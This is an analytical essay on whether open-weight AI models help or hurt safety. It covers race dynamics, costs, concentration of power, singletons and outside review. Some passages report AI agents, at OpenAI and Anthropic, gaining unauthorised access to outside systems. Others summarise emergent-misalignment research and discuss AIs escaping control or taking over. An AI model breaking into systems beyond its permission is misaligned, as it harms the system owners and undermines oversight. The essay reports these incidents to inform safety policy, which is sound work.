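The cancellation holds only if waiting would not make anyone safer. Suppose a developer counts ruin as a loss of 100 units. If the risk of ruin is 20% whether the developer or its rival goes first, its expected loss is 20 units either way, and it may as well race. If waiting would reduce the risk to 10%, the developer's expected loss would fall by 10 units, and it will race only if being first is worth more than that. The trap Tan describes is therefore real, but only when each side is sure that the other will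 go ahead regardless.

His remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe systems and to have the winner share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model with a promise to share the prize. By its formula, two teams with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge can each expect a payoff of one sixth when *µ* is 1, compared with one half if both took complete precautions. Even teams that care only about themselves therefore have a lot to gain from a binding agreement.

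*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that self-interest can lead them to pause. A pause is more likely when the winner would gain less and the front-runner is less sure of winning. Openness could create both conditions by spreading the gains and making the outcome harder to predict, so a closer race does not always increase the risk.

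### The chance that somebody goes ahead

Openness may also add developers. Bostrom argues that if enough of them are close to the frontier, at least one will probably be willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. If each developer has a chance *p* of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 14% with 3 developers, 40% with 10 and 64% with 20. The risk rises even though no single developer has become more reckless, because the world depends on all of them being careful.

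Developers' decisions are correlated, because developers read the same research and live through the same political crises. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis in which each developer has a 50% chance of going ahead, and that nobody goes ahead otherwise. Each developer still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is now about 9% with 3 developers and 10% with 20, so the number of developers hardly matters compared with how likely a crisis is.

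Developers also respond to one another, which can increase the risk. If each of 20 developers expects somebody to go ahead, and that expectation raises its own chance of going ahead from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one does rises from 64% to 88%.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found this kind of behaviour among 338 people who played a simple game in pairs. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

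Players did not choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. This effect comes from an exploratory analysis of a game played for small stakes, so it is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that one reckless developer can make others more reckless.

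In the formula, *n* includes only developers who could build the dangerous system. Thousands of people may download and adapt an open-weight model, but almost none of them can train a better one than the leading laboratories have. Counting them in *n* would greatly overstate the risk.

### Do open-weight models threaten the lead?

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open-weight models threaten the front-runner's lead very little. He estimates that the best open-weight model is about six months behind the closed frontier, within the range of the measurements given earlier, and expects this gap to continue. If developers make the closed models safe but the open ones are dangerous, he argues, people will have six months to prepare, with help from the safe models. He therefore thinks the danger of an open-weight model taking over the world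 is limited, and he is neutral about banning such models.

In 2016, Alexander objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, he expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it, because training takes too much computing power.

This is a good reply to the fear that any open-weight release lets the whole world catch up with the leader, but Bostrom's example makes it less comforting. If the leading developer completes its AI in January and an open-weight equivalent follows in July, the developer has six months of lead. It can spend them on control work or, if its system is already safe, launch in January and use the system to help the world prepare, but it cannot use the same six months for both. Alexander's argument assumes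 that closed models are already safe, and he acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to make them safe.

The leader's lead also differs from the lag of open-weight models, because it is measured from the nearest rival, open or closed. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of a closed rival and five months ahead of the best open-weight model. Its lead is one month, and would still be one month if every open-weight developer stopped publishing tomorrow, so the leader would be no freer to pause. When several closed laboratories are close together, open-weight releases by developers behind them are therefore not what prevents a pause.

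If a frontier laboratory publishes its own methods, the one-month lead could disappear, because its closed rivals have the computing power to use a better training method at once. Bostrom's argument applies much more directly to this kind of openness than to releasing the flaw-finding model from the earlier sections, which is already weaker than the leading laboratories' models.

Open-weight models may make leaders less willing to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, since open-weight models there are catching up. A leader that believes this will hesitate to pause even if its lead is larger than it thinks.

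### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

A longer lead helps only if the leader uses it well. Anthropic's record is some evidence that a developer may do so. At an event held by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, Dario Amodei said that the company had delayed releasing its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure the model was safe. On 30 November 2026 he announced another delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, so the company did not lose all of that time.

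OpenAI also paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. These pauses show that companies can slow down under tight competition, which a strict reading of Bostrom's argument would rule out. But six weeks is a quarter of the time in his example, and neither company gave up its place near the front for long. The first Claude was also far from the kind of system he had in mind.

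The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives slight support to the idea that leaders are more careful. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, although this result depended on what else the analysis included. Winners made more unsafe choices on average than losers, as expected when unsafe moves are faster.

A developer can also use its lead to get further ahead. If the new AI makes researchers three times as fast, they can do six months of control work in two, so a three-month lead is enough. But the developer could instead use that AI to speed up work on its successor. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else. If developers believe it could, even responsible ones may cut corners to win, and the leader has a reason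 to use its extra months to gain power instead of improving safety. If no lead is decisive, losing one matters less and pausing is easier.

### Agreements in place of a lead

If all the developers who could overtake the leader agree to pause with it, the leader does not need to be ahead. This was the idea behind "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed within a day or so. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

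The signatories wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

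The statement does not mention openness, but it shows that many people inside these companies share the premise of Bostrom's argument. It came from laboratories that already kept their best models closed, so secrecy had not given any of them a long enough lead to feel free to pause. The signatories were still a minority, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, though Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement played down the danger.

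On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest laboratories in favour within nine hours. These public statements matter in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, where firms race or pace themselves depending on what they expect the others to do. But calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, and a company that plans to race also has a reason to call for one, since it gains if its rivals slow down.

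An agreement is difficult to put into practice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Holland & Knight adds that American antitrust law may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei said in November that only a law can make every company comply, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

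Each side of an agreement also needs to see what the other is doing, for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Openness about progress could therefore make a pause easier, even where openness about methods would make it harder.

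If the closed laboratories did agree to pause, open-weight models would matter more than they do now. In the earlier example, a closed rival one month behind stopped the leader from pausing. If that rival joined the pause, the nearest developer outside the agreement might be an open-weight one five months behind. The paused laboratories would have about five months before it caught up, or somewhat longer if it had relied on copying their newest models. To pause for longer without losing their lead, they would need that developer to join too.

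## Who gains, and who ends up in control

A closer race makes it harder for the leader to pause, but also harder for one developer to keep the benefits of AI to itself. Those benefits include the money people save by using cheap models today and, if somebody builds superintelligence, a say in what happens afterwards. An analyst has to assess the two separately, because people who save money now may never get that say.

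### What it takes to use free weights

GLM-5.3 is free to download, but the file is about 743 gigabytes. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026) recommends running it on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. In late November, Spheron rented out all eight for $38.96 an hour, or about $28,000 a month. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Dugan's *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (2026) puts the cheapest suitable machine at about $27,800 a month.

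Most users therefore pay a company to run the model for them. These hosts charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. A heavy user might need 50 million tokens a month, which Moonshot sells for at most $750. Renting a whole machine would cost that user 37 times as much, so it makes sense only for an organisation with about 40 or more such users.

Even that may be optimistic. Spheron calculates that a customer who runs GLM-5.3 on eight rented chips breaks even with Z.ai's prices at 3.36 billion tokens a month. But it also expects the chips to produce only about 175 tokens a second, or about 450 million a month. On those figures, the customer never breaks even and pays about seven times Z.ai's price, even with the chips running day and night. Large hosts do much better because they answer many requests at once.

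Nobody has to pay for a copy of the weights, and several companies can sell the same model. But people who want to run a model on their own computer still have to choose a much smaller and weaker one.

### Who saves money

Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, compares developers' July prices for a million tokens of output (about 750,000 words). Anthropic's Fable cost $50, Kimi K3 $15, GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about $0.87.

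According to Head Topics' *Gartner Predicts Open-Weight Models Will Handle 90% of Enterprise AI Workflows*, the research firm Gartner found that an open model can cost a twentieth as much as a frontier model. But open models use more tokens and repeat steps more often, so the saving on a finished task is five- or sixfold. The head of a new software company says in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team spends weeks fixing its mistakes.

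Companies that switched report large savings. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending, partly by moving staff to Kimi and GLM models. According to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, the start-up Lindy AI cut the cost of running its assistant by 90% when it replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's. Such reports overstate the typical gain, since companies whose switch went badly have little reason to publicise it.

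Surveys of usage are better evidence. MIT Sloan describes Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Open models were 87% cheaper to use but handled only 20% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving work to open models wherever they offered better value would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Their estimate is probably too high, because they extrapolated from one marketplace and treated models with similar test scores as interchangeable.

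Many users have since moved to open-weight models. These models handled 72% of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2026 but received only 27% of the spending, according to figures from the consultancy Capgemini that Marchandon reports in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Developers on OpenRouter can change models very easily, so they move before other companies do. In August, Kulp (2026) still found open weights far from the norm in large businesses, in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. But open-weight models' share of tokens used by the software company Databricks' business customers rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. The telephone company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according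 to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026).

People who never use an open model may gain too. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a cheap alternative limits what closed developers can charge, if customers could credibly switch to it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that closed developers cut prices after each major open release. It also finds that the market became less concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about 2.2 equally large companies to nearly five.

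Open models probably explain only part of the fall in prices. Prices fell about 600-fold over the period, so a price cut would have followed almost any event. More efficient chips and software also lower prices, as does competition among closed developers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* warns of a two-tier market in which the strongest reasoning models remain too expensive for most people. A teacher who wants a text translated would lose little by using the cheaper tier, but a small law firm may lose a lot if its opponent can afford the better one.

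### Where the rest of the gains go

Hosts earn money from models that they did not pay to train. Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts open-weight models for other companies, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year in July, and Inc. Russia reports that investors valued it at $17.5 billion. Start-ups save the cost of training a model from scratch, as the coding company Cursor did when it built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Chip makers gain no matter who hosts the models.

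Developers have begun to claim some of this money back. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that a hosting business whose group takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use Kimi K3 commercially. When the weights came out, seven hosts offered the model on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. The licence may be one reason they did not undercut it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but its own terms for GLM-5.3 require hosting businesses with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review. To judge who will gain from a release, an analyst should check the licence terms before comparing prices.

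There is little evidence on poorer countries, since most of the published savings come from American companies. Bostrom expected free software to have some equalising effect, but only for people with the hardware and skill to use it. Cheap hosting removes much of the hardware problem. A university can also train an open model further on a language that the original developer neglected, whereas users of a closed model have to wait for its owner to do so.

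Open weights give governments some independence, because a ministry that already has the weights can keep using them whatever the American or Chinese government decides. In June 2026 American officials briefly cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 days later and has been courting governments that want to run AI on their own machines.

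A state gains influence when its companies publish open models. Gordon reports that the Chinese government sees a soft-power benefit in the world using Chinese AI, and that Chinese developers accept lower profits to make their models a standard. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) put China's share of downloads from Hugging Face at 17.1% in the most recent year it covered, against 15.8% for the United States. Fortune (2026) cites a later study by Hugging Face that put the Chinese share at 41%. The two studies probably count different things, and a download doesn't prove anybody used the model.

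*Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) argues that the most widely adopted open models will determine which languages work well and which cultural assumptions enter everyday tools. This power is real but limited. China cannot take back a model that a foreign bank has already downloaded, whereas the United States could take back Fable. China's leverage over the bank is that it can withhold the next model.

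### Competition, control and freedom

The strongest argument in the July 2026 letter is economic. Its signatories argue that open weights create rivalry among developers, hosts, chip makers and application companies, which keeps the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands. Customers can also adapt a model to their needs, keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Amodei accepts nearly all of this in his reply for Anthropic, though he says open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The price and usage figures support both the claim about competition and his qualification.

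The argument about control applies fully only to customers who run the model themselves, because those who use a host still hand over their data. Fireworks AI disclosed two security incidents this autumn in which intruders reached the data of several customers, including Uber and the software company Notion. But an open model still gives hosted customers two protections that a closed model doesn't. They can take the same model to another host, and the developer can't retire it or change it overnight.

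Some people value openness for reasons other than money. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. If AI becomes central to life, Alexander writes, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Yeomen were small farmers who owned their land, so no lord could evict them. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, warns that if only a few closed services exist, a government can more easily interfere with what people can ask and learn.

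The events of June show that it is reasonable to worry about losing access. But owning a model gives less independence than the comparison with yeomen implies. A farmer could live off his land for generations, while a model becomes outdated within months and its owner depends on somebody else to publish the next one. Few people can afford the machine that Kimi K3 needs, so most users of the strongest models have to rent access from a company. Being able to choose the company is still worth something. The argument is strongest for small models, which a person can own and run outright, and which are also less likely to be dangerous.

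Anyone free to use a model without permission is also free to misuse it. Someone who cares about liberty still has to weigh users' independence against the safety of the people whom misuse might harm.

### How to discount for interest

Nearly everybody who argues about openness would gain from the policy they recommend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, considers why several companies oppose a ban on Chinese models. As OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips, Nvidia may have more need of the companies that run open models. Replit builds on other companies' models and wants downward pressure on the prices it pays for them. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, although it sells closed models, may oppose a ban because it fears a government that decides which models companies can offer.

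Amodei's proposed limits on distillation would slow Anthropic's rivals, as chip controls would. Governments have interests too. In July, when open models were winning China users abroad, President Xi Jinping promised to "uphold openness" in AI. By October his government was proposing export licences for the strongest open models. Its support for openness seems to depend partly on how much it has to protect.

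An analyst can weigh a claim by asking how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Nvidia would almost certainly praise open models whether or not they made the world safer, so its praise is very weak evidence that they do. An admission against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. Suppose a closed developer has a 60% chance of admitting that open models threaten its sales if they do, and a 10% chance of saying so if they don't. The admission then multiplies the odds that the threat is real by six, which raises a probability of 50% to about 86%.

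Anthropic made such an admission when it warned in the prospectus for its share sale that customers may move to cheaper options, including open-weight models. The factor of six would be too high here, because companies list remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the warning is consistent with the usage figures, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate it to investors.

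A source's interest in the outcome is a reason to discount its testimony, but not its arguments or data, which an analyst can check. Spheron, for example, rents out chips, but its own speed and price figures were enough to show that renting them is a poor deal for most users. Dismissing everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to consult, because the people who know most about AI tend to work for companies that sell it.

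### Monopoly and the singleton

Bostrom's political problem concerns AI so capable that whoever controls it might control the future, rather than AI as a product. Preventing a monopoly on such AI was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued in 2015 that if everyone has AI, no small group can have an AI superpower.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but adds that it also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, which leaves no major global coordination problem unsolved. A world dictator would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world government or an arrangement between states strong enough to bind them all. Someone can therefore oppose a small group taking control and still hope for a singleton.

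His main reason for wanting a single power is that some future technology may make destruction much cheaper than protection. His example is a microorganism that would devastate the natural environment and be cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to guard against. With many independent powers, somebody will eventually release it, by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail plot. If each of 20 powers has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one does so within a century is 86%. For a single power with the same annual risk, it is under 10%.

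Bostrom's second reason concerns digital minds, AI systems that may be capable of suffering. Their owners would profit from making more copies until another copy earned only what it cost to run, and the copies might have bad lives. Software crosses borders easily, so if one country passed laws to protect them, the work would move elsewhere, and only a world able to coordinate could protect them.

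He therefore judges that the political effects of a closer race are probably bad on balance from the standpoint of reducing existential risk. He is less sure that they are bad for people alive today. A closer race makes it more likely that most people get some share of a future civilisation's resources. Those resources could be so large that a person gains far more by going from nothing to a small share than from a small share to a large one.

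There are good replies to the case for a singleton. One is that independent states can agree on narrow rules without merging their power. Amodei thinks China and the United States may be able to cooperate against AI-made biological weapons because both would suffer from them. Another is that nobody outside a singleton can correct its mistakes. Twenty powers means more actors who could cause a catastrophe, but a single bad government with superhuman AI and no rivals could last forever.

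A third reply is that it matters which singletons openness prevents. In the invented figures below, openness prevents many takeovers by a small group and a few of the shared arrangements that Bostrom would welcome.

| Outcome | Mostly closed development | More open development |
|---|---|---|
| A small group captures the future | 25% | 10% |
| A singleton that many people share in | 15% | 10% |
| Many independent powers | 60% | 80% |

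In this example, openness prevents 15 captures in every hundred cases but adds 20 divided worlds. If every capture is a disaster and shared singletons are safe, openness is better as long as fewer than 75% of divided worlds end in disaster. If only half of captures are disasters, because some small groups would rule well, that limit falls to 37.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people fear a small group with total power more than a divided world with very dangerous technology. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either danger, and Bostrom doesn't offer one.

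Openness also can't prevent somebody from seizing control by adding a secret advance to everything others publish. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army and a security service. Other companies' decisions to publish their weights would make little difference to that danger, unless the published models helped the victims defend themselves.

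### Computing power or ideas

Openness may also change which kind of actor ends up in control. If everybody has the same algorithms, those with the most computing power have the advantage. Rich companies and governments can buy it, and governments can control who else buys it. Bostrom expected that openness would in this case leave power distributed roughly as it was before advanced AI arrived. That might appeal to people who would rather have existing governments and voters in charge than whichever laboratory happened to make the right discovery.

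The effect of openness reverses if the world already has more than enough computing power and lacks only an idea. A closed developer has to make every discovery itself, which favours large groups. If everybody publishes, the winner may be whoever builds on the published work and adds the last idea, which could be a small group that represents nobody.

Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* people who work for *y* years then finds it with probability

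1 − e<sup>−*rny*</sup>,

and finds all of *k* necessary ideas with that probability raised to the power *k*. Take a rate of 0.05, which means one discovery of a given idea per 20 years of one person's work, and a period of ten years.

| Ideas needed | One researcher succeeds | A team of five succeeds | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 15% | 84% | 5.4 times |
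| 3 | 6% | 77% | 13 times |
| 5 | 0.9% | 65% | 69 times |

The lone researcher has a fair chance of solving a problem that needs one idea. If the problem needs five, the team is 69 times as likely to succeed, because the lone researcher's lower odds on each idea compound. If other people publish four of the five ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises from 0.9% to 39% and the team's from 65% to 92%, which leaves the team a little over twice as likely to succeed.

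The figure of 2.3 understates the team's advantage in a race, because the team and the lone researcher may both find the idea within ten years, but only the first to find it wins. When a single idea is missing and somebody finds it, the team is first five times out of six, in proportion to its size. Openness therefore doesn't make a lone researcher the favourite, but it can make it likely that one of a thousand small groups will beat the few large ones.

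The model assumes that developers need only ideas, but the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that computing power matters too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* credits a new design with improving scaling efficiency (roughly, how much a model gains from a given amount of training) by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. But K3 also has 2.8 times as many parameters, and Moonshot's account doesn't separate the effects of the new design and the larger size on the finished model.

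GLM-5.3 looks like a clearer case for the importance of ideas. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and kept its size and design. Further training raised its score on a test of long programming tasks from 46 to 67, a large advance without a larger model. But the additional reinforcement learning also took computing power, and Z.ai has not published how much.

Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because computing power sets the limit. He bases this on the scaling laws, which describe how models predictably improve with more computing power and data. Gordon's account gives some reason to doubt this. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came close to the frontier at least six months sooner than Amodei had expected. Meituan, a Chinese company known for delivering food, trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made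 chips, and according to the magazine, the model matched American models from February.

These cases show that developers with fewer chips can follow closely, but not that they can lead. Leading takes more computing power, and none of these developers has overtaken the American laboratories across the board. The cases suggest that a developer currently needs a great deal of computing power to compete at all, and that the ranking among those that have it depends in large part on ideas. A lone researcher with a brilliant idea would have to sell it to one of these developers or join one.

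If ideas become public and influence depends on computing power, a few existing powers benefit. Bostrom thought computing power was fairly widely distributed, but training a frontier model now costs too much for all but a small number of companies, and the United States limits who can buy the best chips. Influence would go to those companies and the states that can direct them, with little left for ordinary people or most governments.

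Developers may also start using computing power to produce the ideas. In Bostrom's model, *n* counts people. If AI systems can do the research, a developer can raise *n* by running more copies, and whoever owns the most chips also has the largest research team. Publishing ideas would then do less to help small groups, since the owner of the chips could find the missing ideas first. An analyst should watch for a discovery that could have the opposite effect, such as a way to train an equally capable AI on a few ordinary machines, because it would let Bostrom's lone researcher compete again.

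### Would many AIs check one another?

People sometimes defend openness in the hope that many AIs will restrain each other. If developers in different countries build systems of similar ability, one that escapes its makers' control can do less damage because the others can detect and resist it. In a modest example of this in July, Hugging Face staff used a Chinese model to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents. But people were in charge, and the Chinese model had no aims of its own that interfered with their work.

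Bostrom doubts that a balance of power among AIs far more capable than humans would protect people. He notes that competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. The AIs might form a coalition, or one might make a discovery that ended the balance. They might also interact in ways nobody foresaw, as simple trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, when they helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes.

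For the hope to work, he says, each AI would need a different goal, none could be able to seize power alone or with allies, and all would have to compete to offer people good terms, as companies compete for customers. But companies behave well partly because a state enforces the law. If no state were strong enough to restrain the AIs, he says, humans would be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which could only attach themselves to a strong power and hope that it won.

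The hope that several AIs will be safer than one also requires that they fail independently. Suppose five systems each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw in their controls. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five systems have one is 1 in 100,000. But suppose all five developers started from the same published model, which has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that every version inherits. Each system still has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, but the chance that all five have one is now about 1 in 20, and adding a sixth system built on the same model would hardly lower it.

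Openness makes shared bases more common, since few developers will train a model from scratch when they can adapt a good one for free. Researchers already do this. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers that used a single family of models, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 49.9% of the open-weight choices. Even if the other half were spread over countless families, the mix would be no more diverse than four equally popular families. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted almost a billion downloads of Qwen models by March, far more than of any other open family. It found a more even split on OpenRouter, where people pay to use models.

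This is evidence of dependence on one base model, but not yet of shared failure. Qwen is a family of many models, and two versions of the same model can behave quite differently after further training. Nobody has shown how often a flaw in a base model's controls survives that training. Closed development doesn't guarantee variety either, because one laboratory may run millions of copies of the same system. Bostrom doesn't settle whether openness would make the world's AIs more diverse, since it adds developers but makes their systems more alike.

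Someone who relies on AIs to check one another should count how many separately trained base models are involved, not how many products. If a hundred assistants built on Qwen all inherited the same flaw, they may provide little more protection against it than one would. Two systems from laboratories that shared neither weights nor training data may provide much more. Publishing a base model does, however, give outsiders a better chance of finding a flaw before it causes harm.

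## What outsiders can check and correct

Outsiders who can study an AI system may find dangers that its developer missed, but they may also find ways to make it more capable. If they speed up both kinds of work equally, openness makes both happen sooner without favoring safety. Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might gain more: people deceive themselves more easily about how safe their AI is than about how well it works, and outsiders may care more about the public good than developers do.

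### Are developers worse judges of safety than of performance?

A company that overrates its model's programming skill soon finds out, because the programs don't run. If it overrates the model's safety, it may not find out until there is a serious accident, so colleagues who share an optimistic view can keep it for longer. Bostrom compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, in which epidemiologists have challenged the flu researchers closest to the work.

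Preparing records for an outsider can expose a mistake before the outsider has checked anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, its staff found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this set contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

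In May, METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the danger from AI automating AI research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had read five passages left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

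In November METR reviewed the next report, from August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of development. Both corrections go in the direction Bostrom predicted. But they concern one company, which invited the reviewer in, and METR may lean towards finding risks because it exists to look for them.

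It is less clear that developers judge performance well, and their impressions of it can also mislead if nobody measures it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, since somebody who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

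Outsiders can correct groupthink only if they can see the evidence, because outsiders without the data also made mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Do outsiders care more about safety?

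Everyone benefits if advanced AI is safe, whether or not they paid for the research, so a company has less reason to fund safety research than the research's value to the world would justify. Volunteers, universities and charities may be more willing to work on it. Bostrom adds that outsiders can also have selfish reasons to contribute, and that these may favour capability research, because it can be more fun and a better way to show off skill.

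Even if outsiders care about safety, openness may not raise safety's share of the work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and openness brings in 500 outsiders, 100 of them on safety. The share rises from 10% to 13%. If 400 of the laboratory's researchers already worked on safety, the same outsiders would lower the share from 40% to 33%, because safety work would grow by a quarter and capability work by two thirds.

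An exceptionally careful group therefore has a reason to stay closed. Bostrom warns in a note that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful whether or not they are, so they can easily use this argument as an excuse.

Some people inside the leading companies seem to think this way. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with considerable effort on its safety culture, but describes staff who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, came to the opposite view of his own company and resigned in October, saying that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough.

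A laboratory's opinion of itself is very weak evidence. An analyst should look for something a careless laboratory would be reluctant to do, such as letting a reviewer publish criticism the laboratory cannot block.

### What open weights add to safety research

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways open weights help researchers. Outsiders can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, test attacks with the tools that real attackers would use, and study the model's internal workings, which hosted services don't normally expose. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in promoting open weights.

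Outsiders can discover some failures in a model without having its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's paid customisation service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code.

Finding out what happens inside such a model takes more access. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in three families of open-weight models, some with only half a billion parameters. In a companion study, the same group found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad answers. Suppressing it mostly stopped those answers, even in models trained on different harmful data. They needed the weights for this. OpenAI could do similar work on its own models, but public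 weights let a small team do it without permission and let others repeat it.

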